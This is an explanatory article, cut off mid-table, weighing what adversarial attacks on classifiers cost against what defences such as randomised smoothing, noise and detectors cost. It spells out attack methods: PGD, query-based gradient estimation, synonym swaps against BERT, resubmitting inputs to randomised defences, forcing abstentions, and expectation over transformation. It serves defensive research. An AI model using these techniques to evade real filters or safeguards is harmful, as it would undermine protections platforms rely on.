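# Noise averaging and detectors as costs on attackers, and what they cost the defender

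## What attacks cost and what defences cost

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Much of it concerns adversarial inputs, which somebody has changed on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden answer. A spammer wants junk mail to pass a spam filter, and a user who posts banned pictures wants the site's image classifier to let them through. The defender can run the model on many noisy copies of an input and take a vote, add noise to the model's answers, or add a detector, which is an extra model or test that flags probable attacks. None of these measures stops every attack, but they can make attacks take more effort. In exchange, the defender uses more computing time, loses accuracy and refuses some innocent inputs. Judging whether a defence is worthwhile requires comparing the attacker's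 extra effort with these losses, which is difficult because they are measured in different units.

### Adversarial inputs

The usual example, reprinted in reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, which is too small for people to see. GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, then labelled it a gibbon instead of a panda.

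Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples mostly with arithmetic. In a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can shift every value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the total. The total then rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. An image has many thousands of values, so the tiny changes add up to a large one, and neural networks behave enough like this simple model to share the weakness. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its changes mostly cancel out. Defences that average over noise rely on this difference.

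Text has no pixels to adjust, so attackers replace words instead. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, took a line from a film review, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality", and replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The meaning is the same to a human reader, but the sentiment classifier's output flipped. Their program, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn to find those that most affect the model's score, then tries synonyms for them until the classification changes. Against BERT, a leading language model of the time, it cut accuracy on such review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed about one word in six and ran the model 166 times per sentence.

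Whether word-swapping attacks preserve meaning is disputed. Human judges gave TextFooler's altered review sentences the same label as the originals 92% of the time. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, concluded that 96% to 99% of the cases they analysed from four such attacks did not preserve meaning. A change in meaning can defeat the attacker's purpose, for example when a spam message no longer advertises its product.

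An attacker's effort goes into searching for changes that work, because changes made without a search may achieve nothing. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, added a preset amount of misspellings, stray spaces and a polite closing phrase to a handful of spam messages, and the filter still caught them.

### What the attacker knows

How much work that search takes depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show which small change to the input would raise the model's error fastest. A black-box attacker can only send inputs, called queries, and look at the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the terminology of the US standards agency NIST, also lists gray-box attackers, who might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. A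 white-box attacker is never worse off than a black-box one because, as *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out, an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Adaptive attacks matter because a defence can look excellent against attacks that ignore it. Hummel and colleagues rounded the pixel values of some adversarial images to 16 levels, which raised a digit classifier's accuracy on them from 32.47% to 46.56%. But they had built those images against the classifier without the rounding, so the gain, which they present only as an illustration, shows little about an attacker who expects it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already faced some kind of adaptive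 attack from their own designers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the designers of the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### How the search works

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common yardstick. For an image it runs as follows:

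1. Fix a limit ε on how far any pixel value may move, and start from a random point within that limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has gone past the limit, set it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
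5. Return to step 2, for as many rounds as the budget allows.

In symbols, with x the current image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and Π the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Each round requires one gradient computation. The effect of extra rounds can be seen in tests by Hummel and colleagues on their digit classifier, which is right 98.63% of the time on clean images. They compared a single-step gradient attack with 20-step PGD, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

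| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Accuracy after 1 gradient step | Accuracy after 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

At the smallest change, the extra computation adds almost no damage. In the middle of the range, twenty steps at 0.15 do nearly as much damage as one step at 0.20, so an attacker can use more computation instead of a larger change. But the gains from extra computation run out. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were all close together, with no outliers.

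A black-box attacker has no access to the model's gradients but can estimate them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes one method. The attacker picks a random direction, queries the model a small step from the input in that direction and in the opposite direction, and records the difference in the probability of the desired answer. The average of many such directions, each weighted by its difference, approximates the gradient. The attacker then runs PGD with this estimate instead of the true gradient. With a budget of L queries and N queries per estimate, the attack gets L/N steps.

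The cost of an attack depends heavily on how much of its output the model reveals. Ilyas and colleagues attacked one image classifier under different limits on what the attacker could see, each time trying to force a particular wrong label. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker could see all the class probabilities, 49,624 when it could see only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million when it could see only the top label. One commercial image classifier of the time charged $2.40 per thousand queries. At that rate, the median attack would cost roughly $28 in the easiest case and $6,500 in the hardest.

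The number of queries an attack needs falls as attackers' algorithms improve. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, measured a median of just 328 queries for RayS, an attack that uses only the model's labels. Its task was easier, though, because any wrong answer counted as a success.

### The two bills

Attack cost is whatever the attacker spends to succeed: the size of the change to the input, gradient computations, queries, flagged queries, lost accounts, time and money. Defence cost is what the defender spends to avoid being fooled: computation, delay, lost accuracy, abstentions (cases where the model declines to answer) and wrongly refused inputs.

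Even on one side of the ledger the units resist conversion. Consider queries. A query that a content filter flags as bad can bring a suspended account, while an unflagged one costs next to nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the attacker's cost as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_{0} + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where the Qs count queries, c₀ is the base price of any query and c_flagged the extra price of a flagged one. By this measure the economical RayS attack looks less economical, since 244 of its 328 queries get flagged. The same researchers built stealthier attacks, but the stealthiest cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. That is worth doing if a flagged query costs about a thousand times as much as an unflagged one, and otherwise probably not. They concede that the true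 prices are hard to estimate and vary between applications, and recommend that researchers report both counts and leave the prices to the reader.

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) measures an attack by the number of accounts it uses up on the social network X. It assumes that X suspends an account after ten violations and allows each account 2,400 posts a day. A stealthy attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones then uses up 10 accounts on the flagged queries and about 400 on the unflagged ones. The figure of 400 assumes that the attacker opens a new account whenever the daily limit runs out. A patient attacker could send the million unflagged posts from a single account in about 417 days. Neither estimate includes the chance that somebody notices the attack, and *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even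 a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

The burden on the defender is also hard to measure. Running a model a hundred times in parallel may add little delay but multiply the computing bill by a hundred. Lost accuracy is even harder to measure, because whether it is worth accepting depends on how often attacks come. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compared an undefended image classifier with one trained to be more robust, which was less accurate on ordinary pictures. With every error counted equally, the robust model was the better choice only if attacks made up at least about 7.1% of the inputs. Errors are seldom equally bad, though, since missing a piece of malware can do more harm than blocking a holiday photo.

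We also can't infer the defender's loss from the attacker's gain. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition. The intruder gains only if the system mistakes them for someone allowed in, so many errors that hurt the defender are useless to this attacker.

### Fewer fooling inputs, or a harder search

"Raising the cost of an attack" can mean that fewer inputs fool the model, so the attacker has to make a larger change or finds nothing within the allowed limit. It can also mean that the same inputs fool the model but take longer to find. The query counts of Ilyas and colleagues are a clear example of the second meaning. Hiding the classifier's probabilities raised the median number of queries per attack more than 200-fold, but the classifier itself didn't change, so every image that fooled it before would still fool it.

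Many researchers do not consider a defence more robust just because it makes the attacker's search harder. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence could rest on real computational hardness, as cryptography does, but they do not count a defence as computationally hard to break if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

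This is surely the right standard for comparing models. For someone running a filter, though, an attacker who gives up at $6,500 has in practice been stopped. But an attacker often pays for the search only once because, as Goodfellow notes, they can keep resending a single input that works. Over 10,000 uses, a $6,500 search costs 65 cents per use. Inputs that fool one model also often fool another, so the attacker may search on a private model and send only the finished input, avoiding almost all of the defender's query charges. A defence that forces the attacker to make a larger change to the input is harder to escape, because every input sent has to include that change.

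A defence can make PGD fail merely by spoiling the gradients, leaving the fooling inputs where they were. Researchers call this gradient masking. One symptom is that black-box attacks, which should be weaker, still work. Even without gradient masking, a failed attack proves little, because a better one may succeed later. Only a proof can rule out fooling inputs within a given distance. Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a guarantee, using the model's votes on noisy copies of the input.

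### A filter with a million inputs a day

Suppose a filter receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. Each run of the model uses 1 unit of computing, so the filter uses 1,000,000 units a day without any defence. Voting over 100 noisy copies of an input uses 100 units.

If the defender votes on every input, the total rises to 100,000,000 units a day. The 100 attacks account for 10,000 of those units, and benign inputs account for the other 99,990,000. The defender therefore uses 1,000,000 units per attack, whether or not the vote gets that attack right. This figure excludes any loss of accuracy.

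## Voting over noisy copies of an input, and the guarantee it gives

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs a model called the base classifier on every copy and returns the most common answer. The base classifier combined with the noise and the vote is called the smoothed classifier. The noise is much larger than a typical adversarial change and is intended to mask it.

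Voting over enough noisy copies of an input can give a provable guarantee of robustness. Researchers used this kind of voting before 2019, at first without any proof and then with guarantees that were smaller than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the largest guarantee that the vote shares alone can support. Their two procedures, PREDICT and CERTIFY, are still standard.

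In symbols, with f the base classifier and g the smoothed classifier:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise ε follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ on each pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so both procedures estimate them from a sample of noisy copies.

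### From votes to an answer

PREDICT gives an answer for one input:

1. Make n copies of the input and add fresh noise to each.
2. Run the base classifier on every copy and count the votes for each class.
3. Take the two classes with the most votes.
4. Compute how likely a fair coin would be to split those votes at least as unevenly.
5. If that probability is no more than a limit α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

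Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, so PREDICT has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer. With 100 copies and two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 votes to be returned. The smoothed classifier's true answer can still be wrong about the picture.

### From votes to a radius

CERTIFY also returns a certified radius, the size of change below which the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same:

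1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues use 100) and note the leading class.
2. Run it on a large number n of new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on the class's true share of the vote that holds with confidence 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second sample is necessary because a class that led the first one by luck would look stronger than it is.

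The radius comes from a theorem. Suppose the base classifier returns class A on at least a share p_A of all possible noisy copies and returns every other class on at most a share p_B. Then the smoothed classifier returns A for every input closer to the original than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Distance in the theorem is the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

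If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. CERTIFY always counts the votes that did not go to A as if they all went to one other class, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula shortens to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the runner-up class had only 5% of the vote, the full formula would give 0.73.

A radius of 0.64 is small. An attacker limited to it can change one pixel value by 163 of its 255 levels, or a thousand values by about 5 levels each. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, each value moves by less than half a level. The change that turned the panda into a gibbon moved every value by about one level, which at this image size is an ℓ₂ distance of about 1.5.

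### Why no smaller change can flip the vote

The proof for two classes, A and B, looks for the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed votes.

1. The attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ too.
2. All we know about the base classifier is that it returned A on a share p_A of the original cloud. The proof has to find out how low A's share could be in the new one.
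3. Points further along the direction of δ become more likely after the move, relative to how likely they were before. The worst base classifier therefore returns B on the points furthest along that direction and A on all the others. The boundary between its two classes is flat and at right angles to δ.
4. For this classifier, A's share of the vote after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change.
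5. A keeps its majority as long as that share is above one half, which is true whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a change of size 0.3 can cut A's share to 75% at worst, and a change of size 0.5 can cut it to 61%. A change of size 0.64 may tie the vote.

The argument doesn't depend on the base classifier's internal structure, so it works for networks of any size. In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that had been made to work on full-size images from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. The radius is the largest that the vote shares alone can guarantee, because for any larger change to the input there is some base classifier with the same shares whose majority vote switches. A particular network may be far more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that never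 changes its answer but has a certified radius as close to zero as they like.

Voting does not make every model more robust. If the base classifier is linear and has two classes, like the weighted sums that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial inputs, the smoothed classifier gives the same answers as the base classifier, and the certificate only measures the distance to an unchanged boundary. Voting can help where the boundary is irregular, because a small pocket of wrong answers that contains the attacked image will contain few of its noisy copies.

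### How much noise to add

For a given vote share, more noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. A network trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with the same level of noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, still fell from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 66% at σ = 0.5 and 47% at σ = 1.

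Newer systems put a denoiser, a model that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) also train the classifier on the cases where the denoiser makes its worst errors. The table compares their ImageNet results with results from 2019. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least the given radius, and ordinary accuracy is the share it labels correctly without an attack.

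| Radius | σ in 2019 | Certified, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | Ordinary, 2019 | Certified, 2025 (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | Ordinary, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% | 40% | 68% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 29% | 68% |

(For radius 2.0, the summary table of the 2019 paper misprints σ as 0.50 and ordinary accuracy as 57%. Its full results give the values shown here.)

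At a radius of 1.5, about the size of the panda change, certified accuracy rose from 29% to 56%. That is a large improvement, though the 2025 figures come from only 100 images and could be off by nine or ten points. Nearly half of the images still have no guarantee against a change of this size, which people can't see.

The choice of σ remains a compromise between ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy at large radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, show this on one off-the-shelf ImageNet system. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 increased certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from zero to 24.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 74.4% to 56.0%. They ease the compromise by choosing σ for each input, which takes about 60% more computing.

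Lost accuracy can easily matter more than the computing bill. The filter from the earlier example receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. If it lost ten points of accuracy, as the 2019 classifier did when σ went from 0.25 to 0.5, it would make about 100,000 more mistakes a day on innocent inputs, or about a thousand for every attack, counting the attacks that would have failed anyway.

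### How many copies to use

An answer needs far fewer copies than a certificate does. In 2019 PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture with 100 copies, while CERTIFY took 110 seconds with 100,000. Using few copies mainly leads to more abstentions, as the results for σ = 0.25 show:

| Copies | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

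Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on pictures that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong, so using the smaller vote lowers accuracy by only about four points. But at a 12% abstention rate, the filter with a million inputs a day would leave 120,000 of them to be handled another way.

Certificates need so many copies because even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt. If all n copies vote for A, A's true share might still be a little below 100%. The lowest share that CERTIFY can't rule out is α^(1/n), since a class with that share would win all n votes with probability α. This puts a ceiling on the radius, however good the base classifier is:

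$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

With α = 0.001, the ceilings work out as follows.

| Copies | Lowest share not ruled out | Largest possible radius | The same for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each further tenfold increase in computing increases the radius by less. The ceiling also explains why the 2019 classifier with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of zero at radius 2.0. With 100,000 copies, it could not have certified any image at that radius, even if it had classified every copy correctly.

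A defender can measure certified accuracy once, on a test set, and then run only PREDICT on live traffic. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures, which takes about 15 hours on one graphics card at 110 seconds each. For a million inputs a day, PREDICT with 100 copies would need about two such cards, while certifying every input would need about 1,270.

Certifying an input is not much faster than it was in 2019, because the models have grown. Sun, Mao and Vechev report that ordinary smoothing takes 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 copies on an RTX 4090 card. In 2019 it took 15 seconds with 100,000 copies on an older card. Each copy now passes through a denoiser with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, extend CERTIFY to a group of separately trained networks, which increases the computation in proportion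 to the number of networks.

Some recent methods reduce or avoid the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tracks the noise through a locally linear approximation of the model and certifies nearly ten times faster. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses no noise. It belongs to a family of networks designed to limit how fast the output can change with the input, so one run is enough for a certificate. Such networks used to do poorly on ImageNet, and *LipNeXt* scales them to billions of parameters. However, the defender has to design the model to provide the guarantee, whereas smoothing works with almost any model.

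### Predicting the vote instead of holding it

A defender who does want a certificate for every live input could train a second model to predict how the vote would go. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, do this in four steps:

1. Hold a full vote with 10,000 noisy copies on every training input, and record each class's share.
2. Fine-tune a duplicate of the base classifier to predict those shares from the clean input. This is the surrogate.
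3. On a separate set of inputs, compare the surrogate's figure for the leading class with the lower bound from a real vote. Choose one correction t that is large enough to cover the surrogate's overestimates on all but a chosen fraction of these inputs.
4. For each new input, run the surrogate once, subtract t from its predicted share q, and report the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − t).

On four image benchmarks, the share of inputs that the surrogate both labelled correctly and certified was within 0.84 percentage points of the full vote's share. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's share was 70.26% and the full vote's was 70.88%. The surrogate saves as much computation as its preparation used after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, or after about 200,000 on CIFAR-10 if the alternative is a vote that stops early on easy inputs. The filter with a million inputs a day would reach that point within hours.

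The certificates are weaker than these figures suggest. The main results allow a failure rate of 25%, compared with 0.1% in the work of Cohen and colleagues, although Park and colleagues also tested limits as strict as 1%. The more serious security problem is that the correction t comes from ordinary inputs, and the guarantee holds only for new inputs of the same kind. Park and colleagues recommend monitoring or recalibration if the inputs change, but an attacker changes them on purpose. The surrogate is an ordinary network that runs once on the input as it arrives, so an attacker can look for an input that fools the surrogate even where the real vote would have been correct. The method looks very useful for auditing clean data, but using it as the live defence brings back the weakness that the vote was meant to remove.

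### Fresh noise or the same noise every time

PREDICT draws new noise for each query, so the same input can get different answers on different tries. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that an attacker can simply keep resubmitting it. If the chance of a right answer is p on each try, the chance that all of N tries come out right is

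$$p^{N}$$

With p = 0.99 and N = 100, p^N is about 0.37, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one wrong answer. The attack needs no gradients or search. Lucas and colleagues call the effect the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in.

The attack is easy when queries are cheap and harder when refusals have consequences. At p = 0.99, the attacker needs 100 tries on average, and a content filter would flag 99 of them. If an account lasts for ten violations, as in the calculation by Salmani and colleagues, the attacker would use up about ten accounts.

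On CIFAR-10, a smoothed classifier with fresh noise became less robust than one with fixed noise as the number of tries grew, even when each vote used 100 noisy copies. That test took the most common answer without abstaining on close votes. Abstaining helps, since PREDICT, which does so, returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's answer at most 0.1% of the time. But this limit applies to each try separately, so over 1,000 tries the chance of at least one such answer could still reach 63%.

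The remedy is to use the same set of noise patterns for every query, so that a repeated input always gets the same answer. Lucas and colleagues ran projected gradient descent against versions with fixed and changing noise and found them equally robust from about five copies on, although knowing the fixed patterns might be expected to help an attacker. They conclude that the protection comes from combining several answers near the input, and that unpredictability contributes little.

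They also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an input once and removes it with a denoiser before classifying. It withstood the attack on 88% of inputs with fresh noise but only 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised the figure to 83%, and three patterns matched fresh noise, so a little variety in the noise does matter when there is no vote.

Fixed noise has a theoretical drawback as well. PREDICT's 0.1% limit assumes that the noise is independent of the input. An attacker who knows the noise patterns can look for an input whose noisy copies mislead the vote, and then the limit no longer applies. The evidence that fixed noise is just as safe therefore comes from experiments with one kind of attack. Even so, fixed noise seems the better choice where attackers can easily retry, unless the defender is relying on fresh noise to hinder attackers who search by querying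 the model.

### Attackers who aim for an abstention

Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can also make PREDICT abstain at a high rate, without causing a wrong answer, by using a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. Within that radius, the theorem guarantees that the right class keeps a majority of all possible votes, but the majority may be very thin. PREDICT counts only a sample of those votes and abstains when the count is close.

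With few copies, a change much smaller than the certified radius can make PREDICT abstain. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. With 100 copies, the leading class needs 67 votes, and in the worst case a change of about 0.42 lowers its true share to 67%, where PREDICT abstains about half the time. With 10,000 copies, the class needs only about 51.7% of the votes, and the attacker has to make a change of about 0.62 for the same effect, but using that many copies takes a hundred times the computing. Cohen and colleagues also suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin.

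The value of a forced abstention to the attacker depends on what the system does next. If it lets the input through, the attack has succeeded. If it refuses the input, this attacker gains nothing, but the system will also refuse the innocent inputs on which it abstains, which were 12% of all innocent inputs in the 2019 test with 100 copies. If it sends the input to human reviewers, an attacker can add to their queue at will.

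### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, mainly because a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different answer but doesn't show that the current answer is right. An attacked input can also receive a certificate, which then protects the wrong answer within the certified radius. In their extreme example, a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer with 75% of the vote gets a certificate for every input.

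This is a good reason not to treat a certificate on a live input as a sign that the input is clean. It matters less for certified accuracy on a test set, where the right answers are known. If the smoothed classifier labels a clean test image correctly with a radius of 0.64, it gives the same label to every altered version within that distance, whatever certificate the altered version gets. Certified accuracy at that radius therefore estimates the share of traffic that an attacker can't get misclassified with a change of that size, provided that the traffic resembles the test set.

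Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can use the radius to rule out places to search. They would therefore show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, and they doubt that a radius measures an attacker's effort. A radius doesn't measure the effort of searching, and publishing it may even reduce that effort. But it still sets a minimum size for the change an attacker must make, whether or not it is published.

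Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their position. The first is that even a partial guarantee improves security. They agree, but expect that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. The second is that certificates are still a tool for specialists, who understand what certificates don't cover. They answer that the specialists' managers and customers may not. Both answers are predictions about how people will behave, supported mainly by an analogy with differential privacy, where formal privacy guarantees can turn into advertising. The predictions are plausible, but they are a better reason to describe certificates carefully than to reject voting.

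The limits of the ℓ₂ norm are harder to overcome. Against an attacker who changes all d pixel values by the same amount, a radius of R guarantees only R/√d per value, which is why 0.64 came to less than half a level per value. Rotating or shifting a picture usually falls far outside the radius because it changes many pixel values by a lot, even though the content remains easy to recognize.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies the filters that platforms use to recognise banned images when somebody uploads them again. Such a filter computes a compact fingerprint of each uploaded image and compares it with stored ones. The paper's system, DualShield, adds noise to both the uploaded image and the reference image many times and takes a vote on whether they match. It also makes small protective changes to the reference image before publication.

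DualShield's average certified radius was about 0.3, while the tested attacks had ℓ₂ sizes of 40, 90 and 180. Seven of the eight fingerprinting methods had the same average radius to four decimal places, which suggests that the number of copies capped it. The vote still helped far beyond that radius. White-box attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time against the original filters, 43.8% against the vote alone, and 11.8% against the vote with the protective changes added. Sun, Kim and colleagues see the certificate as a complement to such tests, because later attacks may exploit weaknesses that today's attacks miss.

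For six of the eight methods, though, the defence made it easier to escape recognition with simple edits. The share of edited copies that escaped stayed below 10% for five of them, but rose from 0.5% to 23.6% for the sixth, mainly because of cropping and rotation. An uploader could often get past that sixth filter by cropping the picture, whereas before the defence they would have needed an optimised attack.

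## Random noise against an attacker who has the model

A defender can also use random noise without a large vote or a certificate. The system might rotate each image by a random angle, crop it, rescale it or blur it, and then run the model once. This adds almost no computation. The idea is that a white-box attacker will compute gradients for one random version of the image, and the model will then receive a different one.

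Randomness alone has rarely protected much against an attacker who has the model, because the attacker can run the same random transformations on their own computer as often as they like and average the results.

### Averaging the noise away

The standard way to do this is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for a change to the input that works on average over the defender's noise. Each step of projected gradient descent then goes as follows:

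1. Draw m random transformations in the same way as the defender does.
2. Apply each one to the current image and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Average the m gradients. The parts that come from one particular draw tend to cancel out.
4. Move the image by a small step in the direction of the average, and project as usual.

In symbols, with T₁ to T_m the random transformations and the rest as in the formula for PGD:

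$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_{x} L\big(\theta, T_j(x^{t}), y\big)\right)\right)$$

An attack with k steps and m noise samples per step needs k × m gradient computations, so 100 steps with 30 samples each take 3,000 instead of 100. This measures computation, not waiting time, because an attacker with enough memory can process the m samples in parallel, as the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* points out.

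By this estimate, the defender's noise multiplies the attacker's work by m. That overstates the increase for most of the defences that researchers have broken with EOT.

### Five defences that fell without averaging

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) revisited five defences previously broken with EOT. Three of the original attacks came from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and two from Tramèr and colleagues. Gao and colleagues turned off averaging by setting m to 1 and adjusted only the number and size of the steps.

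| Defence | Gradient computations with EOT | Success | Gradient computations without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 30 random crops | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random rescaling and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Activation function with sudden jumps | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector that tests answers under noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

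(The fourth defence isn't random itself. Its attackers used noise to estimate gradients that the jumps had made useless.)

Ordinary PGD works here because it does some averaging. Each step uses a fresh draw of the noise, so if the steps are small, the misleading parts of the gradients tend to cancel over the run. Gao and colleagues also tried a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. Attacks using a total of 50 gradient computations succeeded on every image, whether they took ten steps with five samples each or 50 steps with one sample each.

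These differences are too small in time or money to deter an attacker. If a graphics card computes 100 gradients a second, the attack on random rescaling takes two seconds without EOT and five minutes with it.

EOT starts to matter when the noise is heavy. Gao and colleagues attacked the 2019 smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5, trying to force one particular wrong label with 1,000 gradient computations. The attack succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one sample each, and 40.3% with 100 steps of ten samples each. Heavy noise held this attack back, but the classifier labels only 57% of ordinary pictures correctly.

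Defenders have also tried making the randomness more complicated. A defence called BaRT picks from 25 kinds of transformation, each with random settings, and researchers needed three years to break it. That work took expert time, but it only has to be done once, because later attackers can reuse the method.

### An example with one number

Noise can seem to make a model more robust simply by making it worse. Gao and colleagues show how with an example in which every input is a single number. There are two equally common classes, −1 and +1. Inputs from each class follow a bell curve centred on the class's own number, with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can move an input by at most ε, here 0.5. We can compare four classifiers:

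- The plain classifier answers +1 if the input is above zero and −1 otherwise.
- The noisy classifier first adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1, but keeps its threshold at zero.
- The retrained classifier adds the same noise and moves its threshold to 1, which is the best place for it on noisy inputs.
- The voting classifier takes the retrained classifier's most common answer over very many noisy copies.

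Working through their formulas gives these results:

| Classifier | Right without an attack | Right, and stays right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
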